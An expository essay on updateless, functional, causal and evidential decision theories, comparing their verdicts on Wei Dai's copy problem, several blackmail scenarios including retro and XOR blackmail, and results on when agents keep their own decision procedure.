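In February 2010, Wei Dai pointed out a flaw in this theory. In his example, someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 wants to know what will happen if its output on "1" is A, which depends on the output on "2". If it believes that the two outputs always match, A and B both lead to nothing. If it believes that they always differ, A and B both lead to $10. Either way it is indifferent and may as well say A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and may as well say A too, so they get nothing whichever belief they hold.

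Under the corrected theory, UDT1.1, an agent chooses the whole policy first and then looks up its input in that policy. There are four policies: both copies say A, both say B, copy 1 says A and copy 2 says B, or the reverse. The last two are equally good. Both copies run the same algorithm, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose "copy 1 says A, copy 2 says B", each looks up its own answer and they collect the money.

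McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the ways E in which the world's history might go, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability she gives to E on the supposition that she implements f. She finds the mapping f\* with the highest total, and on receiving X she returns f\*(X). Since X appears only in the last step, she could do the calculation once, before any input arrives, and just remember f\*. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had come close to this idea in 2009. It suggested imagining that the algorithm's creator had enough time to write out a giant lookup table with the best output for every input, and then returning the entry for X.

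Wei Dai's example with number labels shows a flaw that also appears when there is no tie to break. In a version on LessWrong, someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers her either $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and he gives her nothing if the two answers differ. The best policy is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands. But an agent who chooses only her answer to "heads", and treats her answer to "tails" as a separate matter, has to guess what the other answer is. If she thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it is "$20", taking $10 has the higher expected value.

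None of these agents has updated on anything. When MacDermott and colleagues discuss FDT, they warn against confusing not updating with choosing a policy. FDT as published selects only the output for the current observation, but for simplicity they treat it as selecting the whole policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to have the agent choose a whole policy, but they explain in two footnotes that they set this aside because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in dilemmas with several agents. A commenter on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a forum post about when agents can safely follow UDT, called it mystifying that the published theory had gone back to the 2009 approach.

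### A blackmailer with two letters

A small change to mechanical blackmail can show whether this matters to a victim, which the version with a single letter can't. The example below was constructed for this purpose and doesn't come from the literature.

The blackmailer has two versions of her letter, X and Y, which make the same demand and threat. She predicts how the victim would respond to each, and sends one that she expects the victim to give in to. If the victim would refuse both, she sends nothing. But 0.05% of the time she makes a mistake and sends a letter that the victim would refuse, if there is one.

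A victim who would pay after either letter always loses $1,000. One who would refuse after either loses $1,000,000 in 0.05% of cases, for an average of $500. One who would refuse only after X nearly always receives Y and pays $1,000, but 0.05% of the time she receives X, refuses, and loses $1,000,000. Her average loss is about $1,500, the highest of the three.

| Response to X | Response to Y | Expected loss |
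|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $1,000 |
| Refuse | Pay | About $1,500 |
| Pay | Refuse | About $1,500 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $500 |

An agent who chooses a whole policy compares the entries in the last column and refuses both letters. Another agent also doesn't update, but chooses one response at a time. Suppose she receives letter X and expects that she would pay if she received Y. Changing her response to X from "pay" to "refuse" would raise her average loss from $1,000 to about $1,500, because the blackmailer would use Y instead. So she pays. If she had received Y, she would have reasoned the same way about X. Her expectation that she would pay the other letter is therefore correct, and she can't improve her policy by changing her response to only one letter.

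Refusing both is just as stable. An agent who expects to refuse Y does better by refusing X too. So her choice depends on what she already expects herself to do. If she is unsure, she refuses one letter only if she thinks there is at least about a one-in-three chance that she would refuse the other.

This gives the blackmailer an easy way to improve her prospects. At this error rate, a single letter gets her nothing from an agent who chooses one response at a time. If she writes a second version, and the agent happens to expect to pay on receiving that one, the blackmailer gets her $1,000.

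*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, then everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium that gives them all the highest expected utility they could get. The victim's responses to X and Y are like two players who want the same thing. The best policy is always an equilibrium between them, because if changing one response improved the policy, it wouldn't have been the best. But there can be other equilibria, and paying in response to both letters is one. A reply to the post makes the general point that agents who decide separately can end up in a poor equilibrium, and compares this to the 2009 version of UDT.

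The example is also relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote about dilemmas with several agents. It involves the same two people as mechanical blackmail, where the difference between choosing a response and choosing a policy doesn't matter. The difference matters here because the victim's losses depend on how she would respond to two different letters. If her two responses make this a multi-agent dilemma, then the footnote covers many problems that most people would say have one decision-maker.

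### Could the two responses depend on each other?

A defender of the simpler theory can reply that the same decision function produces the victim's responses to both X and Y. If X and Y differ in nothing that matters, the reasoning that leads her to refuse X will also lead her to refuse Y. She shouldn't hold her response to Y fixed when she considers changing her response to X, for the same reason that she doesn't hold the blackmailer's prediction fixed.

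Yudkowsky and Soares use this kind of reasoning. In one of their examples, an agent values being fit at $1,000,000 and skipping any one gym visit at $1,000, and getting fit takes a few dozen visits. A CDT agent always skips, because going today doesn't make her go next week. An FDT agent who sees no relevant difference between today's decision and next week's assumes that she will decide the same way both times, so she goes. If she reasons the same way about the two letters, she compares refusing both, which costs $500, with paying both, which costs $1,000. She refuses, and so avoids the problem without having to choose a whole policy.

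But it has gone away only because the agent was right about how her responses are related. Wei Dai's copies also have no relevant difference between them, but believing that their outputs match is disastrous for them because it makes every option look worthless. Matching can also be the wrong assumption for a victim of blackmail. Suppose that two unrelated blackmailers hold different secrets about her. The careful one threatens a refuser by mistake 0.05% of the time, and the careless one does so 1% of the time. Each demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and always threatens a payer. The best policy is to refuse the careful blackmailer and pay the careless one, at an average cost of $1,500. An agent who assumes that she will treat both alike compares an average cost of $2,000 for paying both with $10,500 for refusing both, so she pays both.

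She could avoid this by noticing that the difference between the blackmailers' error rates is relevant. But to know which differences are relevant, she more or less has to know already how she should respond to each letter.

The discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* includes a disagreement about this question. In one game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two buttons each. They get $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The post's author says the 2009 theory can solve this game because Alice and Bob have the same information, so a single output covers both of them. In another game, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. They get $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The author thinks this game requires the 2010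 version. Alice can't prove what she will get by obeying "press 1", because that depends on what Bob does after a possibly different instruction.

The other participant in the exchange is puzzled by this, since obeying looks better unless Alice thinks her obedience makes Bob's less likely. That seems right if Alice can use probabilities. If she treats Bob's choice as independent of hers, obeying gets her more money whatever he does, so she doesn't need a proof. The author means agents who act only on what they can prove, and concedes that the difference between the two theories might be less clear for other agents.

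The same participant, though, makes a point about the first game that also applies to the two letters. The 2009 theory reaches its answer there through assumptions about correlation, "not via some proposed mechanism which would systematically believe in such correlations". A victim who refuses X because she assumes that she would also refuse Y likewise reaches the right answer by assuming a correlation.

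An agent who chooses a whole policy doesn't need the assumption, because she sets her responses to X and Y together and doesn't have to predict one while choosing the other. The same method gives her the right policy for the two letters, for the two unrelated blackmailers and for Wei Dai's copies. However, the search can be much longer. If the blackmailer had twenty versions of her letter, the victim would have to compare 2<sup>20</sup> policies, more than a million, instead of choosing twenty responses one at a time. In practice the victim could take a shortcut, because the blackmailer doesn't care which version she sends. The victim would only need to compare refusing none, some or all of the letters, for which the expected losses are still $1,000, about $1,500 and $500 respectively.

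## Why can an agent that chooses policies still be blackmailed?

In mechanical blackmail, an agent who chooses a policy without updating refuses to pay, because her model has an arrow from her policy to the blackmailer's prediction. Whether that arrow stands for causation matters when the blackmailer bases the prediction on information collected before the agent chose a policy. The policy can't cause that prediction, so a CDT agent pays even if she chooses whole policies and never updates. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case of this kind, which they call retro blackmail.

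### Retro blackmail

The threat is the one from their story about the trading agent, which can pay a researcher $100 million to stop a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. As before, she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Events happen in this order:

1. The agent's designers write its original source code.
2. The researcher gets a copy of that code.
3. The agent, which knows all this, gets a chance to modify itself. It could, for example, make itself unable to pay her.
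4. The researcher uses the original code to predict whether the agent has modified itself and whether it will pay.
5. If she expects payment, she releases the virus, and the agent pays or refuses.

A program that would make itself unable to pay is safe, because the researcher can work out from the original code that it would do so. A CDT agent, however, declines to modify itself because it reasons that its choice in step 3 can't affect what the researcher finds in code she already has. If the program in her copy would protect itself, no virus is coming and the modification is pointless. If that program wouldn't protect itself, the virus is coming and the agent will want to be able to pay. So the modification can't help and might cost the agent $50 million. The researcher follows the same reasoning in her copy, sees that the agent will stay as it is and pay, and releases the virus.

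Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid the modification. Once the virus is out, an agent with the modification loses $150 million and one without it loses $100 million, so an agent certain the virus is coming would pay anything short of $50 million to stay unmodified. The $50 million limit depends on the agent assigning probability 1 to its copy declining the modification, which they say can follow from how one draws the causal graph. At a probability of one half, the agent would pay no more than $25 million. An agent that paid $49 million and then gave in to the researcher would lose $149 million, while an agent that refused would never have faced the virus.

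In mechanical blackmail, the contract that the CDT victim was willing to buy came before the blackmailer's prediction and influenced it. The modification in retro blackmail also comes before the prediction, but doesn't influence it because the researcher relies on older code. For CDT, it therefore matters when the blackmailer got her information, but not how late she makes up her mind.

An agent that chooses its policy by intervention still pays. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the release of the virus. Intervening on its policy leaves the researcher's copy unchanged, so p is the same whichever policy it chooses. The policy "pay if the virus comes" costs $100 million × p on average, and "refuse if the virus comes" costs $150 million × p, so paying is better for any p above zero. The agent hasn't updated on anything, but it treats the prediction as independent of its policy, just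 as an agent that intervenes on a single act treats the prediction as independent of that act.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that any CDT agent that can rewrite itself will, at any given time, want to become one that does well against predictors who learn about it later. It will leave itself exposed to those who learned about it earlier. They give the example of an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent modify itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. Afterwards, CDT recommends against the same modification, because neither copy can now affect the other.

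An agent can't reason until someone has written its code, so a blackmailer with the original code is always among those who learned about the agent earlier. A CDT agent would turn down the protection even if it were offered before the researcher had stolen anything, because she will be reading the original code however the agent has changed since.

### Two calculators

The CDT agent's reasoning leaves out subjunctive dependence, the relation that makes two distant calculators agree on a sum although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chance of error, such as a cosmic ray hitting one calculator's circuits, only weakens the dependence.

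They use the same calculators to distinguish this relation from two others. If a scribe in Paris writes down what her calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the display, which they count as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, there is no dependence between their colors, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. The calculators don't need a shared history either. Humans and aliens on different sides of the universe could have discovered arithmetic separately, and their calculators would still agree.

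In retro blackmail, the running agent and the program in the researcher's copy are like the two calculators. An FDT agent considers what would happen under each possible output of the computation they share. If the output were "refuse", the researcher would see from her copy that the agent wouldn't pay, so she wouldn't release the virus and the agent would lose nothing. If the output were "pay", she would release it, and the agent would lose $100 million. The agent therefore refuses, without needing to modify itself first.

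### Where does the arrow come from?

All of this relies on an arrow from the agent's function to the researcher's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they assume this arrow rather than derive it. Ideally, they would have an operation that makes a mathematical statement true and works out what else would change. It might give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operation, so they use the "do" operator from causal graphs instead.

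According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that draws the right arrows would have to recognize its own algorithm in a world made of molecules, even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. It would also have to handle an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and agents who act on a rough model of it without containing a copy.

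A real victim, unlike the one in the story, would have to judge what the blackmailer's decision depends on, and a small doubt could change what she should do. Suppose the victim of mechanical blackmail is 99% sure that the prediction depends on her function, and thinks that otherwise the letter would have come whatever her function's output was. Refusing then has an expected cost of 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, while paying costs $1,000. She should pay unless she is more than 99.9% sure that the prediction depends on her function. The agent in retro blackmail can refuse with much less confidence, because the researcher demands two-thirds of what she threatens to destroy. On the same assumptions, it does better by refusing if it is more than one-third sure.

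An agent can do without the graph by proving what would follow from each policy. Soares and Fallenstein apply a version of UDT that does this to retro blackmail, omitting the option to self-modify to keep the problem simple. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that paying leads to 0. It finds none, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too and she wouldn't release the virus. The procedure therefore selects "refuse" without having been told where the agent's copies are.

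This is more a definition of the best policy than a way for a real agent to find it. It requires knowing whether a proof exists, which no computer program can decide in general. It also covers only policies that provably lead to a particular outcome, so it can't handle a blackmailer who makes occasional mistakes.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead considers agents that learn how similar they are to one another. They treat their own deliberation as evidence about what similar agents will do, much as EDT would. The paper proves that these agents settle into a stable pattern of behavior, roughly a Nash equilibrium that takes their perceived similarities into account, if their prior gives some weight to the truth about their situation. But this result is about the long run, and a victim who faces one blackmailer once may not have time to learn.

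### Supposing that a function gives a different output

Even with a perfect graph, an FDT agent who will refuse has to suppose that her function outputs "pay", which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz objects that we have no good models of how to make such suppositions, known as counterpossibles.

He points out that mathematicians do suppose false things, but only to prove them false. Someone who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows until they reach a contradiction. Anything can be derived from a mathematical falsehood. If an FDT agent supposes things in this way, "if my function output 'pay', I would lose $1,000" is true, but so is "if my function output 'pay', the blackmailer would send me a million dollars", which makes the comparison between paying and refusing useless.

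Soares and Fallenstein had found the same fault in their proof-based procedure. They consider a program that always outputs "Low", where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Since the program provably never outputs "Med", the statement "if it outputs 'Med', the payoff is 3" is true by ordinary logic, and the procedure can name Med as the best policy. They credit Benson-Tilsen with showing that the problem disappears when the procedure analyzes itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would choose that policy, so no such proof can exist if arithmetic is consistent. The procedure therefore still refuses in retro blackmail, but this doesn't explain what it would mean for the program that always outputs "Low" to output "Med".

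Logicians have also tried to make sense of counterpossibles without letting everything follow from them. The 2026 paper *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* belongs to a literature that goes back at least to Nolan's 1997 work on impossible worlds. Such a logic could stop an agent from concluding that her blackmailer would send her a million dollars, but she would still need to know whether the blackmailer's prediction changes when her output does, which depends on the graph.

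Schwarz also worries that FDT involves incoherent probabilities. An agent who supposes that her function outputs "pay" presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function outputs "refuse". She is therefore certain of some statements and certain that something they entail is false, which the laws of probability don't allow. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives the maximization of expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences and beliefs, applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

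Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that supposition may well be contradictory. An FDT agent also only has to work out how a predictor would have responded to a different output, which requires far less than a general theory of reasoning from impossible premises. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them.

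The comparison with mathematicians works for an agent who is still deciding. She doesn't know what her function will output, so she can give some probability to each answer without contradicting anything she has worked out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) relies on this in its formal work. In its notation, considering a possible response means considering a sentence like "I do this", which is neither a contradiction nor a tautology to an agent who doesn't yet know her own policy.

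It works less well for an agent who already knows that she will refuse, because her probability of paying is zero. FDT's advantage over EDT was that she could evaluate paying anyway, and she loses that advantage if she has to condition on paying. Soares and Fallenstein warned that conditioning on the output of an algorithm threatens to bring back EDT's difficulties.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT's output for her problem is different may hold fixed its output for another problem. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. A victim might pay a careless blackmailer because supposing that she pays him somehow requires supposing that she gives in to a careful one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent should change all and only the things that depend subjunctively on her output. That is the right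 answer if she already has a graph of those dependencies, but Schwarz is in effect asking how anyone could draw that graph.

Their other defense is that CDT requires impossible suppositions too, since a deterministic CDT agent can perform only one act but imagines performing others. Schwarz replies that when a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if an agent took one box, she is imagining a scenario in which the agent's decision function outputs "one box". This scenario differs from what actually happens, but it isn't impossible. He says that the versions of CDT that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms developed don't appeal to impossible propositions, and that Pearl's probably doesn't either.

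### Supposing a different disposition

Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose she is the kind of agent who refuses in this situation. Such agents are possible, even if some of them don't follow FDT, so the supposition is an ordinary contingent one and the worries about logic and probability don't arise.

This is enough for mechanical blackmail if the blackmailer's prediction responds to the victim's disposition. In retro blackmail, whether it is enough depends on when the agent supposes its disposition began. If the agent supposes only that it is *now* disposed to refuse, the researcher's copy stays the same and the agent pays, as the policy-choosing CDT agent did. To refuse, it has to suppose that its designers originally wrote a refusing program. The researcher would then have copied that program and left the agent alone. No step in this is mathematically impossible, and the link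 between the agent and the copy is ordinary causation.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a similar idea, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They object that the predictor is predicting her actual function, so she would also have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings the counterpossible back. But this objection does not apply if the supposition begins early enough. If the designers had written a different program, the researcher would be correctly predicting that program.

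The alternative covers fewer cases than FDT. Different origins for this agent wouldn't affect a predictor who never examined it or its code and simply reasoned about what FDT recommends, nor would they affect a twin that someone else had built independently. FDT handles both cases, as it handles the aliens' calculators. But an agent doesn't need that wider coverage to refuse blackmail by someone who holds its source code, and it can refuse without supposing anything impossible.

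### When would an updateless agent keep its decision procedure?

A CDT agent wants to stop using CDT before it meets certain predictors. Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would not want to abandon its own decision theory. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it. Their paper offers proofs for both versions of UDT, though they describe these proofs as mathematical sketches.

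The paper proves that UDT1.1, the 2010 version that chooses a whole policy, never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that its expected utility depends only on its outward behavior. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behavior and no modification. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits, then act as it would have if the modification were real. Under the paper's assumption, the two policies are equally good.

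The assumption is a form of fairness, since it excludes environments that punish an agent for how it thinks. Retro blackmail seems to satisfy it, as the researcher only wants to know whether the agent will pay. Sjölander needs a similar assumption to prove that "personal decision theory", an alternative to CDT and EDT, is the best of all decision theories. The proof requires the agents' models to be correct and an agent's decision theory to affect her utility only through the act it leads to. Whether blackmail meets the second condition is debatable, because a blackmailer responds to a predicted act but may predict it by examining the agent's decision theory.

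An agent that keeps its decision procedure isn't necessarily safe from blackmail. The proof for UDT1.1 doesn't require the agent to connect its policy with the researcher's prediction. The CDT agent in retro blackmail doesn't want to modify itself either, and would pay $49 million to stay as it is.

Demski and colleagues see a different problem with their proof. It concerns an agent that chooses all its responses in one enormous calculation, which no realistic agent could do, and such an agent never has to trust its later decisions. They therefore turn to UDT1.0, the 2009 version that chooses one response at a time. This agent may have good reason to modify itself, because its separate choices can fit together badly. To exclude such cases, they first assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers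 it separately. The case of the blackmailer with two versions of her letter violates this assumption. Refusing both letters is better than paying both, but a victim who expects to pay on receiving Y does worse by refusing X.

With this assumption, UDT1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. But the authors call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good. Their final theorem replaces it with several narrower assumptions. Each modification may change only one response and can't force further modifications. Making that change must be exactly as good as already having the changed response in the policy. The agent must know that its later responses will come from UDT1.0, though not what they will be. It must also be certain that the best response it would find on its own is part of the best combination of responses.

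They find the last assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", too strong. It requires the agent to expect that the combination it picks as best will turn out at least as well as the one that really is best. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a document on a personal website, claims to relax the assumption for agents that learn, by allowing an error that shrinks to zero on average over time. Demski has written a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he describes in *understanding trust project update* as an incremental improvement.

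None of these assumptions specifies how an agent should be uncertain about mathematics, including the output of its own program. The best-developed framework for this is logical induction, in which an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it computes for longer. But Demski and colleagues note that the agent's early probabilities can be almost anything. An updateless agent is supposed to do what it would have committed to under its prior, which is bad advice if that prior is nearly arbitrary.

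They would like the agent to use what it has since worked out whenever the predictor uses it too. They model this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the agent pays $10 on heads to someone who would have given it $100 on tails. The coin is biased to an unknown degree, and the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

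Nobody has yet shown how to get this behavior from an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, and *Understanding Trust* ends with conjectures about what a better one would need. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and is studying the related problem of when one logical inductor should trust another, for agents that do update.

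## Why is XOR blackmail a different problem?

In mechanical blackmail and its variants, the blackmailer threatens harm she can cause, and holds back if she expects the victim to refuse. The predictor in XOR blackmail harms nobody. She has found out whether a misfortune has already happened, and she asks for money in a letter that she sends only if its contents are true.

### The letter

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know if the rumor is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out, and predicts what the homeowner would do on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

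1. There are no termites, and the homeowner will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. There are termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

In the letter she explains this rule without revealing which statement is true. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning "one or the other, but not both". The name fits a shorter wording in Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *termite dilemma*: either the owner will pay $1,000 or the building has termites, and not both. Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening anyone with them.

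Soares and Fallenstein's paper introduced the case as "evidential blackmail", using the same trading agent and researcher as their other stories. The agent has invested in a company and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force out the chief executive and cost the agent $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then uses the same rule to decide whether to send a message asking for $100 million.

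### What the policy changes

Soares goes through the four combinations of letter and termites in an exchange with an anonymous commenter on the website of MIRI, the research institute where he and Yudkowsky worked on FDT. If the predictor is perfect, each kind of homeowner can end up in only two of the four.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
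| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The homeowner's policy doesn't affect whether her house is sound. It only determines when the predictor sends her the letter, which is when the house is sound if she would pay and when it isn't if she would refuse.

If p is the prior probability of termites, the expected losses are

Paying: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

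Refusing: p × $1,000,000

so refusing saves $1,000 × (1 − p). With a 10% chance of termites, a payer loses $100,900 on average and a refuser $100,000. Melas Kyriazi (2023), in *XOR Blackmail*, a set of lecture notes, works through the same sum with damage of 100 and a demand of 10, and gets average losses of 19 and 10. The gap is much wider in evidential blackmail. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, against $0.6 million for one that would refuse. It is handing over $100 million because of a danger that it would have valued at $600,000 before the message came.

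In mechanical blackmail, a refuser is also better off by up to $1,000, but there it is because her refusal keeps the program from running. If the blackmailer makes a mistake and a letter comes anyway, she could still save $999,000 by giving in, which makes her policy hard to stick to. A homeowner who gets the XOR letter has no such temptation once she considers what paying would do. Her termites are already in the walls, so paying would leave her with the same repairs and $1,000 less. As Yudkowsky points out, the letter is in effect a free warning for a refuser, although a greedy predictor has little reason to send one except to build her own reputation.

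The predictor's accuracy also matters much less. In mechanical blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a thousand. In XOR blackmail, a payer loses an extra $1,000 every time a letter comes, whatever its arrival indicates about termites, so paying is not worthwhile at any error rate. If the chance of termites is 10%, the policy of paying costs an extra $892 on average when the predictor is right 99% of the time and $508 when she is right 51% of the time.

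### How the theories decide

An EDT agent who has read the letter asks which act would be better news. If she pays, then by the predictor's rule she has no termites, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000, so she pays. The predictor can therefore look for EDT agents with sound houses and collect $1,000 from each.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Soares says the problem works with 99% accuracy, and probably with 51%, if termites cost enough compared with the demand. With a 10% prior chance of termites, an EDT agent who gets a letter from the 51% predictor puts the chance at about 9.6% if she pays and 10.4% if she refuses. That difference is worth about $7,200 to her, so she still pays the $1,000.

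A CDT agent also updates on the letter, but she refuses to pay. Let t be the probability she gives to termites after reading it. She treats paying as having no effect on whether her house has termites, so she expects to lose $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 × t if she doesn't. Refusing is better by $1,000 for any t.

An FDT agent instead intervenes on her function's output. Changing that output changes whether the letter comes but not the probability of termites. Her expected loss is $100,900 if she pays and $100,000 if she refuses, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking two agents who refused and have termites what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would have got the same letter, had the same termites and lost another $1,000. The FDT agent answers that she would still have had termites, but no letter would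 have come.

But FDT's refusal, unlike CDT's, relies on not updating. If an agent set her output to "pay" and then conditioned on the letter, she would conclude that her house had no termites and that she would lose $1,000. If she set it to "refuse" instead, she would conclude that she had termites. So she would pay, apparently for the same reason as the EDT agent. MacDermott and colleagues described this updateful version of FDT.

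The opposite change can repair EDT. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a forum post about whether decision theory needs causal reasoning, defines "updateless EDT" as what results when an EDT agent chooses a policy at the very start. Before any letter comes, learning that she has a policy of paying gives her no evidence about termites. She therefore calculates the same expected losses as the FDT agent, $100,900 for paying and $100,000 for refusing, and refuses.

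| Theory | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, updated on the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays |
| CDT, updated on the letter | $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 | $1,000,000 × t | Refuses |
| FDT, updated on the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays |
| FDT | $100,900 | $100,000 | Refuses |
| Updateless EDT | $100,900 | $100,000 | Refuses |

To refuse XOR blackmail, an EDT agent has to choose a policy as well as ignore the letter. Suppose she ignores the letter but still compares acts. Sending the predictor $1,000 would imply that a letter came and that she has no termites, so she would expect to lose only $1,000. Sending nothing would leave termites at least as likely as before, for an expected loss of $100,000 or more. So she sends the money. In mechanical blackmail, ignoring the letter while comparing acts was enough to make an EDT agent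 refuse, because sending money was evidence of a bad policy and not of anything good.

Someone who is sure that the homeowner should refuse therefore has a reason to reject ordinary EDT, but not yet a reason to prefer FDT or UDT to CDT. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* says that its author had long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. But it argues that the problem gives no reason to prefer CDT to anyone who wants an updateless theory anyway, because updateless EDT also refuses.

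### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

The anonymous commenter in the MIRI exchange found the case suspicious. If the predictor is always right, a homeowner who pays after getting the letter can't have termites, since that would be a contradiction, so she seems able to change whether she has them. The commenter concluded that the best strategy is never to pay when choosing at the start, but to pay when choosing after a letter has arrived.

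Soares's first answer is that paying after the letter arrives just wastes $1,000, because it has no effect on the termites. A causal decision theorist could say the same. Soares's second answer is specific to FDT. The predictor has arranged things so that the homeowner's choice determines which possibilities are consistent. If she refuses to pay, they are "letter and termites" and "no letter and no termites". If she pays, they are "letter and no termites" and "no letter and termites". Paying does make "letter and termites" inconsistent, which is what impressed the commenter, but it makes "no letter and termites" consistent instead, and that is just as probable and just as expensive.

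Refusing rules out the possibility that a letter arrives at a sound house and costs her $1,000. Soares suggests that she assume she doesn't yet know whether her world is contradictory, since the scene may exist only in the predictor's imagination. What she would do there determines whether the scene becomes real. He says that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", and that this is enough.

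He thinks all decisions work like this, and that the point of writing a program that ranks its options and outputs the best one is to make bad outcomes inconsistent with how the program is built. He illustrates this with an agent who can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check. She is told that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her. An EDT agent believes this and takes the $1 to avoid the bad news, which makes the statement true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, and the statement turns out to be false.

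This account of what a decision is also applies to mechanical blackmail, where a refuser makes "the program runs" inconsistent if the predictor is perfect. It doesn't settle whether the homeowner should count possibilities that her letter has ruled out. The commenter and Soares agree about which worlds are consistent under each policy, but the commenter compares only the worlds that contain a letter.

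### Defences of EDT

Eells's long-standing "tickle defence" says that EDT agents go wrong only if they don't know themselves well enough. An act is often evidence of some hidden fact only because both come from the agent's desires, so once she has noticed the desire, the act is no further evidence of that fact. This doesn't help the homeowner, because the predictor's rule connects the termites to what she does, whatever she felt beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and that Jeffrey's ratification procedure, which tests an act on the supposition that the agent has settled on it, doesn't stop her from paying either. She refuses only if she is already certain that she will. They cite Joyce's objection that a theory isn't much of a guide if someone else has to find the right act first and convince the agent that she will do it.

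Other defenders accept that EDT treats acts as evidence and argue that this is a virtue. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed argues that people make better decisions by thinking about what their decisions reveal than about what they cause. The best-known argument for this view, called "Why ain'cha rich?", is that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem foreseeably end up richer on average than two-boxers.

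In XOR blackmail, whether payers or refusers are richer depends on which group is compared. Among people who receive a letter, payers are $999,000 better off than refusers, but among all homeowners who have heard the rumor, payers are $900 worse off on average. Payers with letters do better because the predictor writes to payers only if their houses are sound.

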